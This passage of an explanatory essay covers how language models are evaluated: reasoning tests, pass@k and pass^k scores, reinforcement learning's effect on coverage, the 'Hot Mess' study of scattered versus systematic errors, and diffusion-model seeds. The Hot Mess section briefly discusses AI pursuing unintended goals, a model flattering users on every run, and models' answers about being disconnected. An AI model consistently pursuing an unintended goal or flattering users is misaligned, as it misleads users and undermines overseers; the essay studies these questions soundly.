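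The analogy shows only that reasoning could emerge from training on prediction. Looking inside models gives more direct evidence of whether it has. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model developed an internal record of the state of the board. When they changed that record, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the record rather than simply repeating common sequences of moves.

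Astral Codex Ten also describes work by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Claude represents the quantities involved, such as its position in the line, as points on spiral-shaped curves, and compares them by rotating the curves. Both findings show that next-token training can produce a procedure for working something out, though neither shows how a large model handles a legal question or a proof.

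Predicting likely text is also only part of how companies train current models. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, which for DeepSeek-R1 rewarded answers that a computer could verify as correct.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test whether a model reasons by changing something that should matter to a reasoner and measuring whether the odds of a right answer change. The model's written steps are weaker evidence and cannot settle the question, because a model can write convincing steps and then give an answer that does not follow from them.

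The most basic test of reasoning is to change the problem. If 17 × 24 becomes 17 × 25, the most likely answer should change from 408 to 425, and renaming the person doing the multiplication should make no difference. If a model kept answering 408, or if its accuracy depended on the name, that would be evidence against reasoning. By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names are good evidence of reasoning, while GPT-4.1's are evidence that it relied on familiar words.

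Better instructions should also improve the odds if they contain something useful. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models whose accuracy had changed significantly, including one that listed the known quantities first and others that asked for computer code. For five of the eight models, the difference between old and new questions was no longer significant with any of the four formats. But when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of a question before asking it with an irrelevant detail added, several still performed about as badly as they had without the examples. An improvement is stronger evidence of reasoning when the new instructions supply a missing fact or method.

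Letting a system think longer is the best way to tell whether it reasons or answers at random. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation as it grew. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result does not show how much the retained reasoning contributed on its own.

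Shojaee and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They gave models with and without extended thinking the same total number of tokens, so the models without it could make more attempts. On easy puzzles, the models without extended thinking did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, thinking for longer worked better than making more attempts, which is the opposite of what would happen if the result of each attempt were pure chance. On the hardest puzzles, neither approach worked, however many tokens the models used.

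## Asking the same question many times

Someone who runs a model several times on one task may need only one run to succeed, or may need every run to succeed. A mathematician looking for a proof can discard a hundred failed attempts if the next one works, but a bank that lets a model pay its suppliers every day needs the amount to be right every time. Researchers score these situations separately because a model can do well in one and badly in the other.

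### Two scores for repeated runs

Both scores start from the success rate *p*, the share of runs in which a model gets one particular task right. If the runs are independent, the chance that *k* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) attributes the second score to τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. A model that gets a task right nine times in ten has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

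To score a set of tasks, researchers calculate the value for each task and then average the results. The order matters because averaging the success rates first would give the same score to Model A, which always solves the same half of its tasks, and Model B, which solves every task half the time.

| | Single run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 97% | 3% |

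Model A's success rate on each task is either 1 or 0, so extra runs don't change its results. Model B succeeds half the time on every task, so its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3%, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row is the same. Asking again after a bad answer therefore makes sense with Model B but wastes time with Model A. Both models average 50%, and putting that average into the pass@5 formula gives about 97%, which is correct for Model B but nearly double Model A's actual 50%.

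Models A and B are also the two extremes for models that score 50% on single runs. Any such model must have a pass@5 between 50% and 97% and a pass^5 between 3% and 50%, so these scores show roughly where a real model lies between A and B.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate it from *n* runs with *c* successes. Putting *c*/*n* in place of *p* in the formulas gives biased results. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a researcher makes two runs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The runs produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time, which gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%. Weighted by how often each occurs, these estimates average 62.5%, which is too low.

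The standard estimator avoids this by counting groups of runs. It asks what share of all possible groups of *k* runs, chosen from the *n* that took place, contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. In the example with two runs, the estimates become 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75%. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With four successes in eight runs, 6 of the 28 pairs contain only failures and 6 contain only successes, so pass@2 is about 79% and pass^2 is about 21%. *Think Before You Act* (2026) credits the two estimators to Chen and colleagues (2021) and Yao and colleagues (2024).

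### How success rates vary between tasks

Results on coding problems have been close to Model A. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, and ran each problem five times. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems. The figure would be 100% for Model A and about 6% for Model B. However, most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than usual for this kind of test, and most problems were either very easy or very hard for them. Both would make the results look more consistent.

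Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, seem to vary more. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models 25 banking tasks that involved talking to a simulated employee. Each model in both studies attempted every task eight times.

| Model | Tasks | Single-run score | Solved on all 8 runs | Solved on some runs | Solved on no runs |
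|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 audit | 69.2% | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 audit | 28.9% | 0 | 26 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45 audit | 27.5% | 8 | 12 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 banking | 42.5% | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 banking | 36.5% | 0 | 22 | 3 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same single-run score, but they would be useful to different people. An audit firm could learn which eight workpapers to give Gemini, although it would still want to check them. Kimi completed more workpapers at least once, but completed none every time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 differ in the same way on the banking tasks.

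Eight runs are too few to measure each success rate precisely. A model that gets a task right 90% of the time has a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight runs, so the column for "some runs" includes tasks that a model nearly always solves.

Long tasks probably produce more intermediate success rates because they offer more chances to make a mistake. Each audit workpaper had about ten scored checks, and missing any one of them failed the whole workpaper. Opus 5.5 passed 96% of the checks but completed only 69% of the workpapers without a miss. If it failed each of ten checks independently 4% of the time, it would complete about 66% of the workpapers without a miss.

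The largest of these experiments also found some models closer to Model A and others closer to Model B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.7% of the tasks on a single run. Its pass@20 was 89.4% and its pass^20 was 10.9%, so it was nearly four-fifths of the way from Model A to Model B on both scores. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% on a single run and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, which is much closer to Model A. These pass^20 figures are slightly high because the researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure counts as 36% rather than 0.

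Other results are just as mixed. In *AOI* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in cloud computing solved 16% of 86 tasks on all five runs, 34% on none, and the remaining half on some runs but not others. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found a sharper split on 100 mathematics problems that call for an unusual approach, with 34 that the models never solved and 42 that the original model already solved easily. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of about 3,000 scientific computing tasks on the first attempt and only 27.9% within three attempts. If each attempt at every task had had a 22.8% chance of success, the model would have solved about 54% within three attempts.

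Smaller models often gain more from extra attempts. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of tasks with one attempt and 92.0% within 32, while the smaller Tmax-9B went from 55.1% to 84.0%. With 32 attempts, the small model solved more tasks than the large one did with one. Someone would still have to pick out the successful attempts, which is easy only when software can check them.

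Even for a weak model, though, extra attempts help only on some tasks. A very small reasoning model in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) added three-digit numbers in base 7 correctly on 8% of first attempts, but got 98% of the sums right at least once in 32 attempts. It never correctly multiplied numbers of seven or more digits in 32 attempts.

Stronger models are often closer to Model A. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tested models on data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close together over repeated attempts, while those of GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B moved far apart. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the lowest single-run score of the 11 models in the audit test, was more consistent than several of the others.

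### How training changes the success rates

These differences may come partly from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. The training software then adjusts the model to make the right attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's single-run score, but it may make the model less likely to succeed when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues started the current dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared models before and after such training. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the trained models were much better on a single attempt, but their advantage often disappeared when both versions had enough attempts. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee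 and Yoon, 2026) adds that the base models overtook the trained ones when the number of attempts was large enough.

Training can raise a model's average single-run score while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of runs and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 95% of runs and never solves the second. Its average single-run score has risen from 26% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Training has turned a model like Model B into one like Model A.

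Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why training might neglect the second problem. GRPO, a common training method, scores each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in a group of eight is right, it scores about +2.6 and each wrong attempt scores about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. A problem with a 1% success rate produces eight wrong attempts 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same model, and these changes can eliminate the rare right attempts before training has rewarded them.

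Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics three times and collecting 256 answers to each test problem. The single-run score rose from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. That drop is about as large as the differences between the three training runs, so it is weak evidence that training lowered pass@256. On the easier MATH500 test, the single-run score rose from 34.5% to 74.1%, and pass@256 also rose slightly.

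The overall figures may hide larger changes. Zhou examined problems that the base model solved on fewer than 10% of runs but had a reasonable chance of solving within 256 runs. On these, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points. The size of the loss is hard to judge because Zhou's tables list 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups. A modified version of the training kept the model close to its original behavior on any problem that the base model had failed on all eight attempts. The single-run score then reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, so training can raise both.

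### When coverage rises and when it falls

A model's coverage is the share of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured coverage using 1,024 answers per problem. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics, programming, science questions and a puzzle called BoxNet.

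| Test | Single run, before | Single run, after | pass@1024, before | pass@1024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
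| BoxNet (puzzle) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Training improved the single-run score on all six tests, but coverage rose on three and fell on three. Most of the changes in coverage were small, though the rise on BoxNet was much larger. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, and coverage fell by two problems on one year's competition and rose by two on the next year's.

Whether coverage rose or fell also depended on the model and the training problems. When the researchers trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, its coverage of AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. When they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its coverage of CodeContests fell to 60.5%, even though its single-run score rose to 31.6%.

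Few users would notice the losses. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model still led by 78.9% to 75.9% after 256 attempts, and fell behind only somewhere between 256 and 1,024. Someone who asks once or twice is better off with the trained model. The losses matter more to people who generate hundreds of attempts and use software to look for a correct one, as some mathematicians and programmers do.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate worked solutions, can reduce coverage, as reinforcement learning can. They attribute this to "forks in the road", points where a worked solution follows one of several reasonable routes without any reason given.

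In one of their experiments, a model had to find a path to a target in a branching diagram. When the worked solutions ran from start to finish, the model had to choose a branch before it could determine where it led. Its single-run score kept improving during training, but its pass@k for larger *k* rose and then fell because the model had become confident in wrong branches as well as right ones. When the researchers wrote the same solutions backward from the target, the model didn't have to choose, and coverage stayed nearly perfect.

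In a second experiment, half the training solutions were in ordinary language and half were in computer code. Coverage fell sharply when each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, but much less when it appeared with both. The training data can therefore matter as much as the method.

### Concentration or new ability

One reading of these results is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more dependable on problems it could already sometimes solve, rather than able to solve new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this directly with 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but got right afterward. When the untrained model was sampled 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its individual answers were correct.

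Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining the model, by making it vary the first words of its answers. The model could still produce the missing solutions, but it had almost stopped doing so.

The other reading is that training can add something new. In an experiment that Qu describes, Yuan and others (2025, a different paper from the one on rounding errors) taught models two functions, *f* and *g*, but withheld examples that combined them as *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and use it in new settings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that, although shorter training mainly taught the model to format its answers properly, 2,000 more steps of training modestly improved its reasoning.

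Cheng and colleagues looked for new methods by comparing the base and trained versions of their Qwen model on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, which fits the first reading. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its answers.

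That is suggestive, but 16 answers are a small sample. If the base model used some approach 1% of the time, 16 answers would not include it about 85% of the time. The gain on BoxNet could also come from a method the base model already used, but rarely. Raising a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 would raise pass@1024 from about 10% to 87%, so a problem could appear to go from unsolvable to solvable when the model had only become better at choosing that method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that this kind of reweighting can either raise or lower coverage.

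Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model could do before training. A model that sometimes produces complete solutions can learn to produce them more often, but one that can carry out every step and never puts the steps together may get no reward to learn from. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered all the steps failed to improve for this reason. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough to get them started, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Qu's position seems the most reasonable, since it accounts for both sets of results.

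### Right answers by accident

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability, because some of its many attempts may be right by luck. Qu warns of this problem on tasks with few possible answers. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Sixteen random guesses at a question would include the right option 99% of the time, so the base model's perfect score after 1,024 attempts is almost no evidence that it knows science. The trained model's coverage may be lower partly because its guesses had become less varied.

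Lucky guesses can raise scores even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked answers at random would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Language models do not guess evenly across that range, so this figure does not estimate how many of their successes were lucky. Still, a difference of two problems at pass@1024 is poor evidence about reasoning.

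Luck matters much less for pass^k, because a model that guesses among four options has less than a 0.1% chance of being right five times in a row. For pass@k, researchers can check the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Qu's proposed procedure includes reading a random sample of the base model's successful attempts and reporting how many reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

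## Errors that change and errors that repeat

A success rate shows how often a model gets a task wrong, but not whether it makes the same mistake each time. Suppose two models each answer a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia 20 times. One answers Sydney every time, and the other answers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth five times each. The first model's error is systematic and the second's is scattered. A user who asks the second model twice has a 75% chance of getting two different answers, which is a warning, but a user who asks the first model twice gets Sydney both times and has no warning.

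Statisticians call these two parts of error bias and variance. A bathroom scale that shows 72 kg three times for a person who weighs 70 kg has a bias of 2 and no variance. A scale that shows 67, 70 and 73 kg has no bias, because its average is right, but it has a variance of 6, the average squared distance of its readings from their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the true weight, then

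error = bias² + variance

The error is 4 for the first scale (2² + 0) and 6 for the second (0 + 6). Answers such as Sydney and Perth can't be averaged, but similar formulas work on the probabilities of the different answers.

### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how AI systems fail. A common worry in AI safety is that a powerful system will consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which would show up as bias. The researchers asked whether failures might instead resemble those of a "hot mess", whose actions serve no consistent goal. Their measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of error that is scattered:

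error-incoherence = variance / error

The researchers add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. The result is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is scattered.

The main version of the formula in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) uses logarithms, but the paper shows that when each run picks one option, the result roughly equals the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer divided by the number of wrong runs. A model that answers Sydney 16 times and Canberra, the correct answer, 4 times differs from its most common answer on 4 runs and is wrong on 16, so about 25% of its error is scattered.

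Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about how an AI system would behave, for example if someone wanted to disconnect it. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, they recorded which of the software's tests passed after each attempt.

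The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions and ran the model three times with each, so some of the variation they measured on those two tests may come from changes in the prompt.

Their most consistent finding was that the scattered share of error was higher for questions with longer reasoning, measured by how much a model wrote on average before answering. It was also higher for SWE-bench tasks that took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, the pattern was almost identical at every size, even though the larger models made fewer errors.

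The effect of model size was less clear. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller scattered share. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The share on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

Averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size. If bias² and variance both started at 0.2, averaging 32 answers would cut variance to about 0.006, but total error would fall only from 0.4 to about 0.206. Voting among answers has the same limit. Averaging is also hard to apply to an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

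### A high scattered share with few errors

The scattered share measures how much of a model's error is scattered, but not how many errors the model makes. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of its error is scattered, but it makes hardly any errors, so calling it "incoherent" would be misleading. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, because none of its error is scattered.

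The software tests show why this happens. If a test passes on a share *p* of runs, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so for a single test it equals *p*, the success rate. A test that passes 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and one that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.10.

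Graham and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. They made up sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original paper's code:

| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Scattered share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 94% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |

Whenever a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts all of its error as scattered. So a model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score, higher than a model that picks evenly among the options.

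Measuring inconsistency as the share of a model's errors that vary between runs can make a model look less consistent as it improves. Suppose a small model answers ten questions many times. It gives the same wrong answer to four of them on every run and answers the other six correctly 80% of the time. Overall, 12% of its answers differ from its usual answer to the question and 52% are wrong, so 23% of its errors vary between runs. A larger model always misses one question and answers the other nine correctly 90% of the time. Only 9% of its answers differ from its usual ones and 19% are wrong, but 47% of its errors vary between runs. That share is twice as high because the larger model makes far fewer repeated errors.

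Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues took the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and measured consistency in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed. On all four measures, the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models were more consistent than the smallest. The same was true on GPQA. The Hot Mess paper is therefore better read as showing that scattered errors can make up a larger share of the total error as that total falls. It does not show that larger models answer hard questions more erratically.

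Members of the research team accepted part of the criticism. They had originally called their measure "incoherence", and one reply suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior researcher on the paper, apologized for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. But he defended the measure itself, arguing that RobertM's imaginary model would be safer than one with mostly systematic errors because any unintended goal it pursued would change from run to run.

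That defense makes sense for the researchers' question, which was what a failure would look like if it happened. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model also needs to know how often it fails, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### Longer reasoning on the same question

Models usually write more about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained why errors scatter more after long reasoning. They split the answers to each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length, and did the same on SWE-bench using the number of actions. The longer runs still had a much higher share of scattered error, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

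This mostly answers the difficulty objection, because the short and long runs used the same questions. It also avoids much of the problem that Graham and colleagues identified. If two groups are wrong equally often, a higher scattered share must come from more disagreement among the answers, not from a smaller total error.

However, the comparison does not show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. A run that takes an unusual approach early might both need more steps and end in an unusual answer. On GPQA, the different sets of example questions could also have affected both length and answer. Another critic on LessWrong suggested that a long argument can make more options look plausible than a short one, which would be a fact about the questions rather than the models.

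When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, however, accuracy improved and the scattered share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may therefore be a sign that a run has gone wrong, but that is not a reason to choose a lower reasoning setting.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether each of seven models gave probability estimates that fit together, and found no link with reasoning length. For example, a model that gives a 50% chance of rain, a 40% chance of a delay if it rains and a 10% chance if it stays dry should put the overall chance of a delay at 25%. Wordings of the same question that led to longer reasoning produced neither more nor less coherent estimates. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned agreement between runs, but it suggests that the effect of length may not extend to other kinds of consistency.

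### How far the conclusions reach

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent. They compared such failures to industrial accidents, and in their blog post they imagined an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. RobertM objected that experiments on current and very small models cannot support predictions about systems far more capable than people.

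Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. He also argued that two of the paper's three comparisons of intelligence and scatter showed a clear positive relationship. But neither tested ordinary language models. One was a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The other used very small models trained to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The mixed results on easy and hard questions came from the third comparison, which used real language models.

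The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers did not think training had rewarded the wrong goal on any of them. They expect systematic error to dominate when training rewards the wrong goal. A model trained to please users, for instance, might flatter them on every run. The paper is therefore weak evidence about whether a future system would consistently pursue a harmful goal.

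Some of the scatter may not be error. Graham and colleagues note that a model can give conflicting answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. Hägele and colleagues show Sonnet 4 switching between two answers on almost every run when asked about being disconnected. That could mean the model has no stable view, or that it had to make a choice it had no reason to make. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, predicts that much of the scatter on long tasks comes from models losing track of information they received early. Repeating that information just before the decision would test this, but the post reports no results.

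### Mistakes that survive a rerun

The Hot Mess experiments date from the summer of 2025, and newer models seem to rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 questions with little ambiguity, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Each model kept to a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. The researchers chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, so this result is weak evidence about difficult tasks. It also does not show that the answers were right.

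Coding agents often repeat their mistakes. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 SWE-bench tasks and ran each task five times. For most tasks, a model succeeded either on all five runs or on none. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes worked, and on 19 of the 50 tasks all five were wrong. Someone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have missed these failures.

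Five runs are too few to prove that a model always fails a task, but the failed fixes also resembled one another. GPT-5's wrong fixes for the same task had an average text overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different tasks. Some of that gap is expected, because two attempts at the same fault often edit the same lines. Mehta concludes that the agents were misreading the task in the same way each time. Asking GPT-5 to explain the fault before editing the code raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

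Mehta's results also fit the finding about length. Tasks on which a model submitted five wrong fixes tended to have shorter runs, though the correlation was weak. A model that misreads a task at the start may finish quickly and confidently, whereas one that keeps searching has more chances to reach a different result each time.

Systematic errors may also be harder to remove by making models larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer with greedy decoding and on 15 sampled runs. As the models grew, errors that varied between runs became much less common, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This matches what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions in Hot Mess, though it looks like the opposite of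 their result on the hardest ones. Factual questions may be more like the easy group, since a model that has learned a common misconception has little to work out and can repeat it every time.

Tan and colleagues also tested a method for detecting errors by measuring how much a model's answers to the same question differ. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On trivia questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 0.92 for scattered errors but only 0.52 for self-consistent ones, because there is no disagreement to measure when every run gives the same wrong answer.

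A user who reruns a question faces the same limit. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It always gets 80 right and always gives the same wrong answer to 10. On the other 10, it is right half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A single run is wrong 15% of the time. If the user accepts an answer only when five runs agree, about 11% of the accepted answers will still be wrong. Almost all of these will be systematic errors, which would remain even after 50 runs.

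The slot machine comparison leaves out this risk. A slot machine's losses are scattered, so a player who keeps pulling the lever will eventually win something, but a language model can give the same wrong answer every time while appearing dependable. To catch that kind of error, the user needs evidence from outside the model, such as a software test or a reference book. A different model can also help. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

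## Images and open-ended writing

A request for a birthday poem or a picture of an astronaut riding a horse has no single right answer. Two runs can produce completely different results that are both good, so variation is not in itself an error, and a success rate has no clear meaning. It is more useful to ask how much the results vary in quality and how much they differ from one another. People often complain that some of an image generator's attempts are much worse than others, and that attempts at open-ended writing are too much alike.

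### From random noise to an image

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, often over a few dozen steps. The layout takes shape in the early steps.

Most of these models work on a compressed version of the image. To make a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, the model SDXL starts from 65,536 random numbers. After the last step, a decoder expands the result into an image made of more than 3 million numbers.

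At each step, the model takes the current noisy image, X, and the prompt, which is the user's written description, and predicts the noise, ε. A common method called DDIM then calculates a slightly cleaner image:

X_next = α_next × (X − σ × ε) / α + σ_next × ε

Here α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in the current image, and α_next and σ_next are the amounts after the step. The fraction is an estimate of the finished picture. The formula mixes some of the predicted noise back in, but less than before. Suppose one number in the image is 1.1, α is 0.6, σ is 0.8, and the model predicts a noise of 1. The estimate of the finished value is (1.1 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.5. If α_next is 0.8 and σ_next is 0.6, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. On the last step σ_next is 0, which leaves only the picture. The prompt affects every step, because the model predicts different noise for "a green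 dog" than for "a red cat".

This formula is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the starting noise, which the seed determines. The same prompt, settings and seed therefore give the same image, apart from small rounding differences, while a new seed gives different noise and a different image. A language model, by contrast, makes a new random choice at every token.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2024) tested this by starting an image with one seed and switching to another partway through 40 steps. The switch made no visible difference, whether it came early or late. This result follows from the formula for DDIM, the method used in the test, which adds no new noise after the start. The test did not cover methods that add fresh noise at every step.

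### How much depends on chance

A user who dislikes an image can try again with another seed. *Naïve PAINE* (Kim, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compares this to playing slot machines, because every attempt begins with a random draw and takes time and computing power. The paper then measures how much the draw matters.

Researchers used several diffusion models to generate 20 images for each of 50 prompts. They reset the seed for each prompt, so all 50 prompts used the same 20 starting noises. They scored the images with PickScore, a program that predicts which images people will prefer for a given prompt.

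Both the average score and the spread around it depended heavily on the prompt. The starting noise determined where an image's score fell within a prompt's range, but a noise that produced a high-scoring image for one prompt was hardly more likely than any other to do so for another prompt. The models also differed in which prompts they handled well.

A slot machine, by contrast, has the same odds whatever the player wants. However, the experiment compared prompts about different subjects, not different wordings of the same request. Someone who needs a picture of a hand, which older models often draw badly, can't improve the odds by asking for a landscape. PickScore was also trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt, so it is a better guide to which of two hands looks right than to whether a picture of a hand is better than one of a landscape.

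Kim and colleagues used these results to build a tool, also called Naïve PAINE, that evaluates the starting noise before the image model runs. For each image model, they generated 20 images for each of 5,000 prompts, giving 100,000 combinations of prompt, noise and score. They trained a small predictor on most of these and kept the rest for testing. When a user enters a prompt, the tool draws 100 noises, predicts a score for each and sends only those with the highest predicted scores to the image model. Choosing ten noises this way took about 0.04 seconds on a professional graphics card.

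The tool can also ignore the noise and predict the average score for a prompt, which could warn a user that a model will struggle with it. These predictions were off by less than 4% on average, but guessing the overall average for every prompt would be off by only about 5%, because the scores fall in a narrow range.

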